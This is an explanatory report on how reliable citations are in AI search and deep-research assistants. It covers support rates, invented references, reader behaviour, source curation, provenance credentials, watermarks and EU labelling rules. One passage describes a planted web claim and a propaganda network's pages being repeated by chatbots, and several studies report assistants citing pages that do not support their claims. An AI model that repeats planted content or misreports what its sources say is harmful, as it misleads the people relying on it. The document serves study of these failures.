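Mistakes multiply in "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report. Typically, one program reads the pages, another writes notes, and a third assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). In the three systems they tested, programs that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while a program that summarised all the results of a search at once made mistakes in 62%.

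In one of these systems, the program that assembled the report introduced 85% of the errors. Only about 31% of those errors were claims that its material didn't support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. A sentence with a bad citation can therefore still be true, and the evidence may be somewhere in the system's notes. These figures are rough because an AI judge classified the errors, and it matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences.

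### Three tests for a citation

A citation must have a working link to a page that is on the right topic and supports the claim, meaning that the page states or clearly implies it. Software can check the link by trying to open it, but someone or something has to read the page to check its topic and whether it supports the claim.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from calculus. A sentence describes the Taylor series, a way of approximating a function, as a finite sum and links to an online textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so the citation fails the most important test, which is whether the source supports the claim.

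The same thing could easily happen with ibuprofen. Suppose the assistant cited an NHS page for the sentence "a few days is fine for most people whose blood pressure is under control", but the page only advised people on blood-pressure medicines to tell their doctor first. A reader who glanced at the link would see a trusted name and the right drug. A page can also support a claim and still be wrong, so choosing sources is a separate problem.

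### Precision and recall

Researchers summarise the third test with two measures that, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), come from a 2023 benchmark called ALCE. Here is an invented four-sentence answer that cites two pages, A and B:

| Sentence | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. | A and B | Both pages support it |
| A few days is fine for most people whose blood pressure is under control. | A | The page does not support it |
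| Taking it with food is easier on the stomach. | None | None |
| Indigestion is a common side effect. | B | The page supports it |

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence:

precision = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 3 ÷ 4 = 75%

*Citation recall* is the share of sentences whose citations support them, out of those that need a citation:

recall = supported sentences ÷ sentences that need support = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

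A developer needs both precision and recall because either one alone is easy to inflate. Deleting the bad citation from the second sentence would raise precision to 100%, but half the answer would still have no support. Attaching every retrieved page to every sentence would raise recall but fill the answer with useless links.

Both measures also treat all sentences as equally important, though in this answer the unsupported sentence is the one that would persuade someone to take the tablets. Neither measure can detect an omission, so an answer that never mentions ramipril could score 100% on both and still put someone in hospital.

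### How often the page supports the claim

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models a set of 130 research questions and had them search the web and write reports with citations. Software then matched each sentence to its citations and fetched the pages, and an AI judge decided whether each page was on topic and supported the sentence. The last column below is close to citation precision:

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports claim |
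|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Across the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. All three companies have since released newer models, which may do better, but we shouldn't assume that they do, because GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5.

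Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when models could search more. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

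That explanation is plausible, but a model that searches more may also make more claims, and more specific ones, which are harder to support. A report with 58 supported claims out of 100 could still be more useful than one with 8 out of 10, even though each link deserves less trust. The starting figures may also come from very few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't give the counts, but 11 supported citations out of 14 would produce GPT-5.4's 78.6%.

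Their matching rule may also have lowered some scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. Models often do cite this way, but some of those sentences may have had nothing to do with the cited page.

### Whether the AI judge was too strict

The judge is a bigger worry. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. Leung and colleagues, from the same group, later tested eight AI judges on a report in which they had deliberately corrupted about 60% of the claims. People had checked the correct verdict for each of the 624 pairs of claim and citation. The judges caught most of the corrupted claims, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. If Onweller and colleagues' judge was similarly strict, their support scores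 are too low.

Their own results limit how much too low. The judge passed 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's citations, so even if every one of those citations was good, it rejected at most 23.2% of good ones. Suppose it was exactly that strict with every model and never passed a bad citation, which is the most generous assumption for the models. GPT-5.4's true score would then be:

47.7 ÷ 0.768 ≈ 62%

So more than a third of its citations would still fail, unless the judge was stricter with GPT-5.4 than with Opus 4.5.

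In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, and about a third had serious problems with sourcing.

The journalists' figures are the share of answers with bad citations, so the share of citations that were bad could be well below a third. If 10% of citations were bad and each answer had four, about 34% of answers would have at least one bad citation (1 − 0.9⁴). The rate per citation matters more to a reader who checks only one link, while the rate per answer matters more to someone who acts on the whole answer.

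### Invented references

Some citations fail the first test because the page never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten older models. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses didn't work, depending on the model. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so the researchers counted them as invented. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive never copied, so the true figures could be lower.

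On a second set of questions, about 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine didn't work, compared with 4% in mathematics. Over all subjects, 9.4% of its links failed, whereas only 1.1% failed in Onweller and colleagues' test of the same model. The two tests used different questions and different search software, so a company can't assume that a model will cite as well in its own product as it did in someone else's test.

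AI assistants' references to academic papers used to be much less reliable. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early study in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that didn't exist. Assistants that search can copy a reference from a real page, which should help, but invented references have now spread into published research. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports an analysis of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that found invented references in 1 in 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 in 277 in early 2026.

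Other fields show the same rise. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's. The numbers are small, but these authors and their reviewers are trained to check references, and members of the public are unlikely to be more careful.

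Studies that find very high rates of invented references in published work deserve some suspicion. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of the references in a group of AI survey papers were invented. Most of those were errors in how the software extracted and classified the references, and the real rate was about 0.14%. When invented references are this rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. At that rate, about 14 of every 10,000 references would be invented. A detector that caught all 14 but wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine references would raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

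### What readers make of citations

People seem to like irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from a public website of the same name, where users put their own questions to two unnamed assistants and voted for the better answer. An AI judge checked the citations in roughly 800 conversations. Each unit increase in supporting citations, on the study's normalised scale, was associated with multiplying the odds of winning a vote by about 1.34 (coefficient 0.29), compared with 1.31 for irrelevant citations (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

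Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. Answers with many links may also be better in other ways, and voters may have preferred them for those reasons.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested the effect of citations separately from the rest of the answer. In it, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in its answers, which came with no citations, one or five. For some participants, the software found the citations by putting the finished answer into a search engine. For others, it picked them at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but trusted them less when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

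Irrelevant citations did almost as well as good ones in Search Arena but did worse in the experiment, probably because they were irrelevant in different ways. In the experiment, a random link could lead to a page on a completely different subject, and participants could see its address by moving the mouse over it. In Search Arena, many of the irrelevant citations were to pages on a related topic, or to sources that supported slightly less than the answer claimed. Readers can quickly spot a page on the wrong subject, but they have to read a page on the right subject to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

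### How many people open the links

Published figures on this range from 1% to 42%, mostly because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to a Google page with an AI summary in which someone clicked a link in the summary | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Cited answers for which a participant moved the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
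| Ding and colleagues | Participants who did so at least once, among those who saw citations | 42% |
| Reuters Institute | All survey respondents who say they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources | 4% |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot news users who say the same | 42% |

The two survey figures are consistent. According to Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through. About 9% of people in the 27 countries that answered this question use chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is about 4%.

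The 1% comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. It counts visits instead of people, and records what people did instead of what they remembered or wanted to admit. Even so, if 42% of users clicked on only a tenth of their answers, they alone would produce clicks on about 4% of answers. The rest of the gap may exist because people exaggerate in surveys and because the two groups of users differ. People who ask a chatbot about the news are unusually keen on news, while many of the people in Pew's data simply saw a summary above their search results. Pew also counted only the first three links in each summary, so it may have missed some clicks.

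Pew found that people clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when there was an AI summary and 15% when there wasn't. The summaries may have caused some of this difference, but they also appeared more often for searches such as questions, where people may be happy with a one-sentence answer.

People may not check references even when they are asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every assistant, yet their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is tiny, but its participants had more reason to open the links than someone who only wants to know whether to take a tablet.

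### What a developer can change

The simplest change is to cite fewer sources and choose them better. One page that supports a claim is more useful than three on the same topic, and in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with one citation as much as answers with five. Longer lists don't seem to be more reliable either. In Rao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 gave 46 links per question and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed. But companies have a commercial reason to add citations, because voters in Search Arena preferred answers with more of them. A company that tunes its assistant to win such votes could end up adding links that don't support its claims.

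Developers can also show the supporting passage beside the claim, so that the reader doesn't have to open the page and search for it. For the kidney warning, the reader would see the sentence about ramipril, diuretics and ibuprofen, quoted from the source. People seem more willing to look at a source when they don't have to leave the answer, since Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over references more often than they clicked on them. Software can check that the quotation appears word for word on the page without using an AI judge.

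A genuine quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the next sentence. Hirsch and colleagues found that 4% to 6% of extracted passages had lost context they needed. A passage saying that most adults can take ibuprofen would be dangerous without the exceptions listed below it, so the software should include the exceptions or at least show where the passage stops. Quoting sources also seems to improve the system's citations. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the report-writing program original passages instead of another program's notes, and told it to avoid uncited information, citation recall rose by about 5 points and precision by 3 to 7.

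An automatic check can catch bad citations before the reader sees them, and dead links are the easy ones to catch. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses, and the share of links confirmed dead fell below 1% for all three. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a website blocked automated visits, though most of those pages probably worked. A much smaller model used the tool badly and kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

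Checking support is harder because the checker makes mistakes too. Suppose an answer has 100 citations, 60 of them good, and the checker wrongly passes 10% of the bad ones. If it also rejects 18% of the good ones, as the most lenient judge tested by Leung and colleagues did, about 49 good citations and 4 bad ones remain, and precision rises from 60% to about 92%. With the strictest judge, which rejected 47% of good citations, only about 32 good ones remain and precision is 89%. Developers should measure how many good citations a checker rejects as well as how many bad ones it catches. Price is a poor guide to choosing a checker. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much as the cheapest, but none was clearly better than the others at testing support.

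When a citation fails the check, the system should first look for another source. If it finds none, it should remove the claim, or keep it and tell the reader that it found no support. Deleting only the link improves the precision score but leaves the unsupported claim in the answer.

The last option is to mark sentences that have no supporting source. An assistant could add "no source found" to the sentence that says a few days of ibuprofen is fine. Without such a mark, readers can't tell whether a sentence without a link needs no citation or failed to get one. But readers may assume that every unmarked sentence is correct, as people seemed to do when an assistant marked only its doubtful words. The assistant should therefore check whether a page supports the sentence, not just whether a link is present, and it should leave sentences that need no evidence, such as "ask a pharmacist", unmarked.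 None of these studies tested such marks on readers, so a company should test them before relying on them.

### Whether unread citations are worth having

Citations may be useful even if people open links in only 1% of visits, because a few careful readers can protect everyone else. Most people never check the sources of an encyclopedia article, but they benefit when someone else checks them and corrects a mistake. The writer also has a reason to be careful, because someone might check any claim.

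This reply is stronger when many people read the same text. If 1,000 people see the same wrong answer and each has a 1% chance of opening the link, the chance that nobody opens it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. People who check citations may not be a tiny minority either, since 42% of the participants who saw citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment looked at one or more of them.

An assistant, however, often writes a new answer for each person. If 1,000 people get 1,000 different wrong answers, about 990 of them will never be checked, and finding a mistake in one answer doesn't correct the others. A few checkers can still help if they report mistakes to the company and it fixes the cause, such as the assistant repeatedly citing NHS pages for reassuring claims that the pages don't make. Readers therefore need an easy way to report a bad citation, and the company needs a reason to act on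 the reports.

Citations also let researchers and journalists check answers on a larger scale. Onweller and colleagues could measure whether sources supported the assistants' claims only because the assistants gave links. A company can use the same links to check a sample of its own answers every week. Links also help people work out afterwards why an answer was wrong.

Without this checking, citations that people don't read can do more harm than no citations, because they make people trust an answer more even when the cited page doesn't support it.

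## Choosing sources and recording where content came from

A citation can pass all three tests and still mislead because the cited page is wrong. A wellness blog, for example, might give the same reassurance about ibuprofen as the assistant did. An assistant's developers therefore have to decide which sources it may use, and should record what it used.

### Where an assistant can look

A developer can let the assistant search the open web, which has something on almost any question, but anyone can publish there. A curated collection contains only documents that someone has chosen, such as the NHS's pages on medicines, so it is usually more reliable but covers less. The developer can also license articles from publishers, who employ editors and have reputations to protect, but a publisher that has signed a contract isn't necessarily the best source for a question about kidneys.

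Citing well-known names can make an assistant more believable. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the United Kingdom. Trust in an AI answer was above 90% when people completely trusted the brand it cited, about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the brand, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it. The survey was for a publishers' trade body, which wants AI companies to value its members' work. Another possible explanation for the result is that people who trust newspapers are more trusting in general. If the effect is real, a trusted name also makes a bad citation more persuasive.

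### A test before a referendum

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares a curated collection with the open web in a study of Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. The service was preparing for a referendum, scheduled for 29 August 2026, on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining.

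The researchers used AI to write 287 questions based on the public debate. A system built on Google's Gemini models answered each question twice, once using web search and once using about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then rated 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

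The reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they examined, or 35%. Of their 110 flags, 87 were for untrustworthy sources and 23 for irrelevant ones. They objected most often that a page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported a primary source second-hand. The answers cited almost six sources each, so the flags covered about 10% of all citations. The reviewers flagged a source in 6% of answers from the curated collection, but they could flag those articles only for being out of date, so the two rates aren't comparable.

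Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so the 35% depends heavily on individual judgement. The reviewers may also have been quicker to distrust sources that oppose the EU. They flagged 27% of citations to one broadcaster that declares an anti-EU stance, though more than half of citations to a tabloid-style site.

The ratings of the web answers gave little sign of which ones had a bad source:

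| Share of ratings in which the web answer | A source flagged | No source flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 90% | 93% |
| Read well in Icelandic | 73% | 83% |
| Kept to the subject | 90% | 95% |
| Contained no invented claims | 84% | 92% |
| Was publishable with minor edits | 47% | 81% |

Einarsson and colleagues conclude that fluency and fit to the question carry no signal about the sources, which is slightly too strong. Each of the first four differences could be due to chance, but they all point the same way, so a larger study might find a signal, though one too weak to help a reader much. The last row shows a clear difference, but the reviewers could see the sources when they made that judgement, unlike a reader who never opens the links, so the difference may partly reflect the flags themselves.

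### What a curated collection costs

Reviewers judged that the model answered the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% of the time with the curated collection. When it didn't answer from the collection, it usually responded that it didn't have enough information. The answers it did give from the collection were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers considered a larger share of them publishable (87% compared with 72%). The collection was more than a decade old, so one that editors kept up to date would presumably cover more, though maintaining it would take their time.

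A service could search its own collection first and the web only when the collection has no answer. Suppose it searched the web only for the 51.5% of questions that the Icelandic collection failed to answer, and those web answers cited flagged sources as often as web answers generally do. The share of answers with a flagged web source would then fall from 35% to about 18%. The service should tell users when an answer comes from the web, since they may assume that it vouches for everything it cites.

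Telling a model which sites to prefer has little effect. Einarsson and colleagues reran the web questions with and without a list of trusted sites in the instructions, and the list raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. A developer who needs a firm limit should have the search software remove other sites before the model sees them, though some of those sites may be good.

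Someone also has to write the list of approved sources, and in Iceland it came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built partly with AI. The project's site became the most cited source in the web answers, and reviewers flagged 10% of those citations. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of approved lists because such lists give editorial power to whoever maintains them, which is especially awkward for a public body before a vote. They discuss alternatives, such as independent ratings of sources and letting users choose which sites a search may draw on, but did not test them. The problem is smaller for a medicines service, because people disagree much less about consulting the drug regulator than about which newspaper is fair.

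A list of whole websites can also be too crude. Reviewers flagged eight citations to Vísir, an Icelandic news portal that most of the public considers politically independent. The citations they flagged as untrustworthy were all to opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir keeps separate from its news. A better list would distinguish between sections of a site, and the service should publish the list with its reasons so that people can object.

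Looking for bad sources doesn't reveal which good ones are missing. None of the system's 287 web answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. In each of two later runs, the system cited RÚV 50 times with the same model and questions and nearly the same instructions. Those runs took place a few days later and collected citations in a different format. If such small changes matter this much, developers need to check the sources again after every update.

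### Faithful answers from unsuitable pages

*Verified Misguidance* is a name for citations that lead to real, working pages but mislead people anyway. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, gave ten models 11,200 questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and examined 761,495 citations. An AI judge applied three tests:

- **Purpose:** does the page's purpose suit the question? An advertisement fails if someone wants a plain fact. About 5.1% of citations failed.
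- **Suitability:** is this type of source credible enough for the subject? A personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine. About 27.1% failed.
- **Fidelity:** does the sentence reflect what the page says? About 30.6% failed.

The published figures imply that about 53% of citations failed at least one test. Blogs and social media accounted for 29% of all citations and company websites for 21%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 9% for research.

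Models that reported their sources accurately often did badly at choosing suitable ones. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misreported its sources in 42.3%. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that no model avoids, and they link it to the companies' search systems. However, models from the same company behaved alike, so the ten models amount to little more than five independent cases, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

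The suitability scores are also approximate. The judge classified each page by subject and type, and a fixed table gave the score, so a kidney specialist's blog scores the same as a wellness blogger's. For most models, the failure rate in subjects such as health and money was nearly double the rate elsewhere, though this is partly because the table sets a higher standard for those subjects.

The most useful result for a developer is that the three kinds of failure were almost unrelated. If they were independent, about 0.42% of citations would fail all three tests (0.051 × 0.306 × 0.271), which matches the observed 0.42%. A checker that tests only whether a page supports a claim will therefore miss most unsuitable pages.

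### Sources that change between runs

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, asked three AI search services the same questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins once a day for nine days. He compared the websites cited in each pair of answers to the same question:

overlap = websites cited in both answers ÷ websites cited in either

If two answers cite six websites each and share three, they cite nine different websites in total, so the overlap is 3 ÷ 9, or 33%. The typical overlap was about 30% for Gemini, 33% to 40% for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. At most 8% of pairs of answers cited exactly the same websites. The sources also kept changing when the running-gear questions were repeated every ten minutes, so new articles on the web can't explain most of the variation.

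Sielinski works for a company that measures how often AI services cite its clients, and the company benefits from showing that such measurements are difficult, but anyone can repeat the test. A person who asks about ibuprofen twice may get different sources, and a company that checks one answer to each question has seen only a sample of the answers its users will see.

### Pages written for machines

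Businesses want assistants to cite them, and a small industry now advises them on how to write pages that get cited, under names such as "generative engine optimisation". Some of this advice may improve the web, since a clear page with a painkiller's dose near the top also helps human readers. But a company that sells painkillers has the same incentive as a health service to write such a page, and usually more money to spend on it.

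Einarsson and colleagues describe a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and saw mainstream assistants repeat it as fact within a day. They also cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated claims from a Kremlin-linked network in a third of responses. The network publishes millions of articles a year, but later research attributed such citations less to the volume of articles than to *data voids*, subjects with little reliable material.

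This makes common questions safer than rare ones. Thousands of sound pages discuss ibuprofen and blood pressure, so one planted page would have to compete with them all. A new herbal supplement may have no independent coverage, so the seller's page could be the only one an assistant finds. A developer can record how many unrelated sources discuss a subject and have the assistant tell the user when there is only one.

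### How a content credential works

*Provenance* is a record of where a piece of content came from, who made it and how it was changed. For images and other files, the main standard is C2PA, which camera makers, photo editors and AI companies use to attach "content credentials". Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI program to draw a chart about painkillers, then crops it in a photo editor:

1. The AI program calculates a *hash* of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image at all.
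2. It writes a statement that contains the hash and says what made the image. It signs the statement with a secret key and stores it in the file, along with a certificate that shows whose key it is.
3. The photo editor adds a second signed statement, with a new hash, a description of the crop and a reference to the first statement.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and whether it recognises the issuer of the certificate.

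If someone later changes "3 days" to "30 days" on the chart without adding a new statement, the hashes won't match and the software will report a problem. If everything matches, the viewer knows which company's software or device signed the file, what history it recorded, and that nobody has altered the file since.

None of this shows that the chart is true. If the pharmacy left out the warning about diuretics, the credential would still be valid. The history is also accurate and complete only if the programs that wrote it recorded each step correctly. A missing credential doesn't prove anything either, because a screenshot creates a new file without one.

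Credentials suit images better than pasted text because an image is usually shared as a file, which has room for extra data. When someone copies an assistant's paragraph into an email, only the characters are copied. Even if a hash were included, correcting a single comma would break the match. Einarsson and colleagues suggest C2PA as one way to show readers where an answer's material came from, but it could do only part of that job, because a credential might prove that an NHS document is genuine but not that the assistant paraphrased it accurately.

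### Text watermarks

A watermark can survive copying because it is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A model often has several suitable next words, such as "overcast" and "grey", and normally picks between them at random. When the text is watermarked, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick instead. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can test whether the words in a passage match those picks more often than they would by chance.

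The test needs a fairly long text. Suppose that, where two words would do equally well, unmarked text matches the key half the time and lightly edited marked text matches it 60% of the time. Over 25 such choices, marked text would average 15 matches, but about one in five unmarked texts would also reach 15 by chance. Over 400 choices, marked text would average 240 matches, and fewer than 1 in 20,000 unmarked texts would reach that many.

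Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that people who drafted the European rules discussed a threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words) with the major developers. A short paragraph about ibuprofen falls below that. Factual text also leaves a model fewer free choices, because a drug has only one correct name.

A watermark match shows that the model was probably involved, but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their drafts could produce marked documents. Anthropic says light proofreading may change too little for the mark to be detected, while a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. Completely rewriting the text removes the mark.

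The person with the bad back already knows that an AI wrote the answer, so they would learn nothing from a watermark. It is more useful to a relative who receives the answer by email. It might also help search software identify pages written by AI, although each company's key detects only that company's text.

### What European law requires

Lawyers distinguish *marking*, which embeds a signal that software can detect, from *labelling*, which shows a notice to people, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires both in different cases. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out these duties:

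| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a chatbot | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | When this is obvious |
| Supplier of a system that generates content | Mark its output so that software can detect it | Source code, very short strings, standard editing |
| Organisation that publishes a deepfake | Label it visibly | Lighter rules for obvious art or satire |
| Organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label it visibly | Text that has had human review or editorial control, under someone's editorial responsibility |

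Public health counts as a matter of public interest, so a website that publishes unreviewed AI articles about painkillers has to label them. A spelling check doesn't count as human review.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. A July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed only the marking duty until 2 December 2026, and only for systems already on the market. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) confirms that this extension has ended. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

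In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that describes one way to comply. The part for suppliers has 95 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the part for organisations that publish AI content has 192 (European Commission, 2026). Tech Policy Press explains that the code combines several techniques because none is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable on its own.

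According to IPTC, a news industry standards body, the code calls for signed metadata, which in practice means C2PA, and invisible watermarks. Suppliers must also give the public a free way to check for their marks. Someone with a suspicious image now has to try each company's checker, but signatories have agreed to make their checkers work together by 2 February 2027.

These rules concern where content came from, so an assistant can comply with all of them and still give dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

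### Whether "made with AI" labels help

In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, 24% of respondents had seen a label on AI content in the past week. This figure does not measure what people learn from the labels.

AI labels seem to make people more doubtful without helping them tell true from false. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of a "false" label. Participants seemed to assume that no human had supervised the AI. Uuk also quotes a Cambridge researcher citing evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

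The label therefore works like a blanket warning, which does more harm than good when most of the content is accurate. It is still useful for images, where people may want to know whether an event took place in front of a camera. Readers of text have more reason to care whether anyone checked it.

Under the European rules, a publisher doesn't have to label AI text that has had human review or editorial control, so a label on an article about painkillers often means that nobody knowledgeable checked it. Readers are unlikely to know about this exception. They would learn more from "An AI wrote this and no pharmacist has checked it" than from "made with AI", and the more specific label might direct their doubt at the articles that deserve it. A publisher could test this by putting each label on both accurate and inaccurate articles and comparing how often readers believe them.

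### What to record for each answer

Because an assistant may use different sources a few minutes later, asking the same question again won't show how it produced an earlier answer. Einarsson and colleagues recommend that public services log and audit the sources they cite. For the painkiller answer, a useful record would include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, since a product's name may stay the same when the model changes |
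| Date and time | 29 November 2026, 21:14 |
| Question | The user's words and any earlier messages in the conversation |
| Instructions and settings | The developer's hidden instructions, and whether search was on |
| Searches | "ibuprofen high blood pressure" |
| Sources retrieved | The address and a saved copy of each page, including those the answer did not cite |
| Answer | The full text, with the source attached to each sentence |

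Recording the pages that the assistant retrieved but didn't cite helps explain mistakes. If the saved NHS page warned about blood-pressure tablets, the search worked and the model left out the warning. If no saved page contained the warning, the developer needs to improve the search or the collection. The record needs a copy of each page as well as its address, because the page may change later. Storing a hash of each copy separately lets the company show that nobody has altered the copy, which could matter if a user complains.

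The company can also use these records to count how often its assistant relies on each website every month. If a supplement seller suddenly appears in hundreds of answers, or a regulator never appears, the company should look into why.

These records contain people's questions about their health, so keeping them puts those people's privacy at risk. The company can store the account name separately, limit who may read the conversations, and delete them after a fixed period. It needs only the list of sources for its monthly counts, and it can keep that list longer without the questions.

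Users can keep a simpler record of their own by saving the answer with its links and the date. They can then show a pharmacist the exact answer they received.

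## Building checks into use

A company's records help it find out why an answer was wrong, but by then someone with a bad back may already have taken the tablets the answer recommended. Developers have tried several features meant to get people to examine an answer before acting on it, such as quoting the source or making them wait. All of these take time, and some make people worse at spotting mistakes.

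### Source text or an explanation

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check AI answers. They asked 162 people to mark AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals as correct or incorrect. The answers covered details such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

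The last two columns below follow from the published averages, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 41% |

People with the AI explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, ranging from 81% to 86%, because people with explanations rejected hardly any right answers. They were as confident as the others. A company that measured only speed and overall accuracy might have chosen the explanations.

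The explanations had an unfair advantage in persuading people because participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. The researchers had actually told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes argued against wrong answers. A model told to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

For short facts, such as a location, all three aids worked about equally well. But for lists and summaries, people judged answers more accurately with the full article than with the explanations. They may also have done better with the article than with the passages, though that difference could be due to chance. Passages of a few paragraphs can easily leave out an item on a list.

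The best aid also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 95% of the time, those with explanations would judge about 95 answers in 100 correctly, compared with 90 for the full article and 84 for the passages. But if accepting a wrong answer were ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the full article would lead to the least harm.

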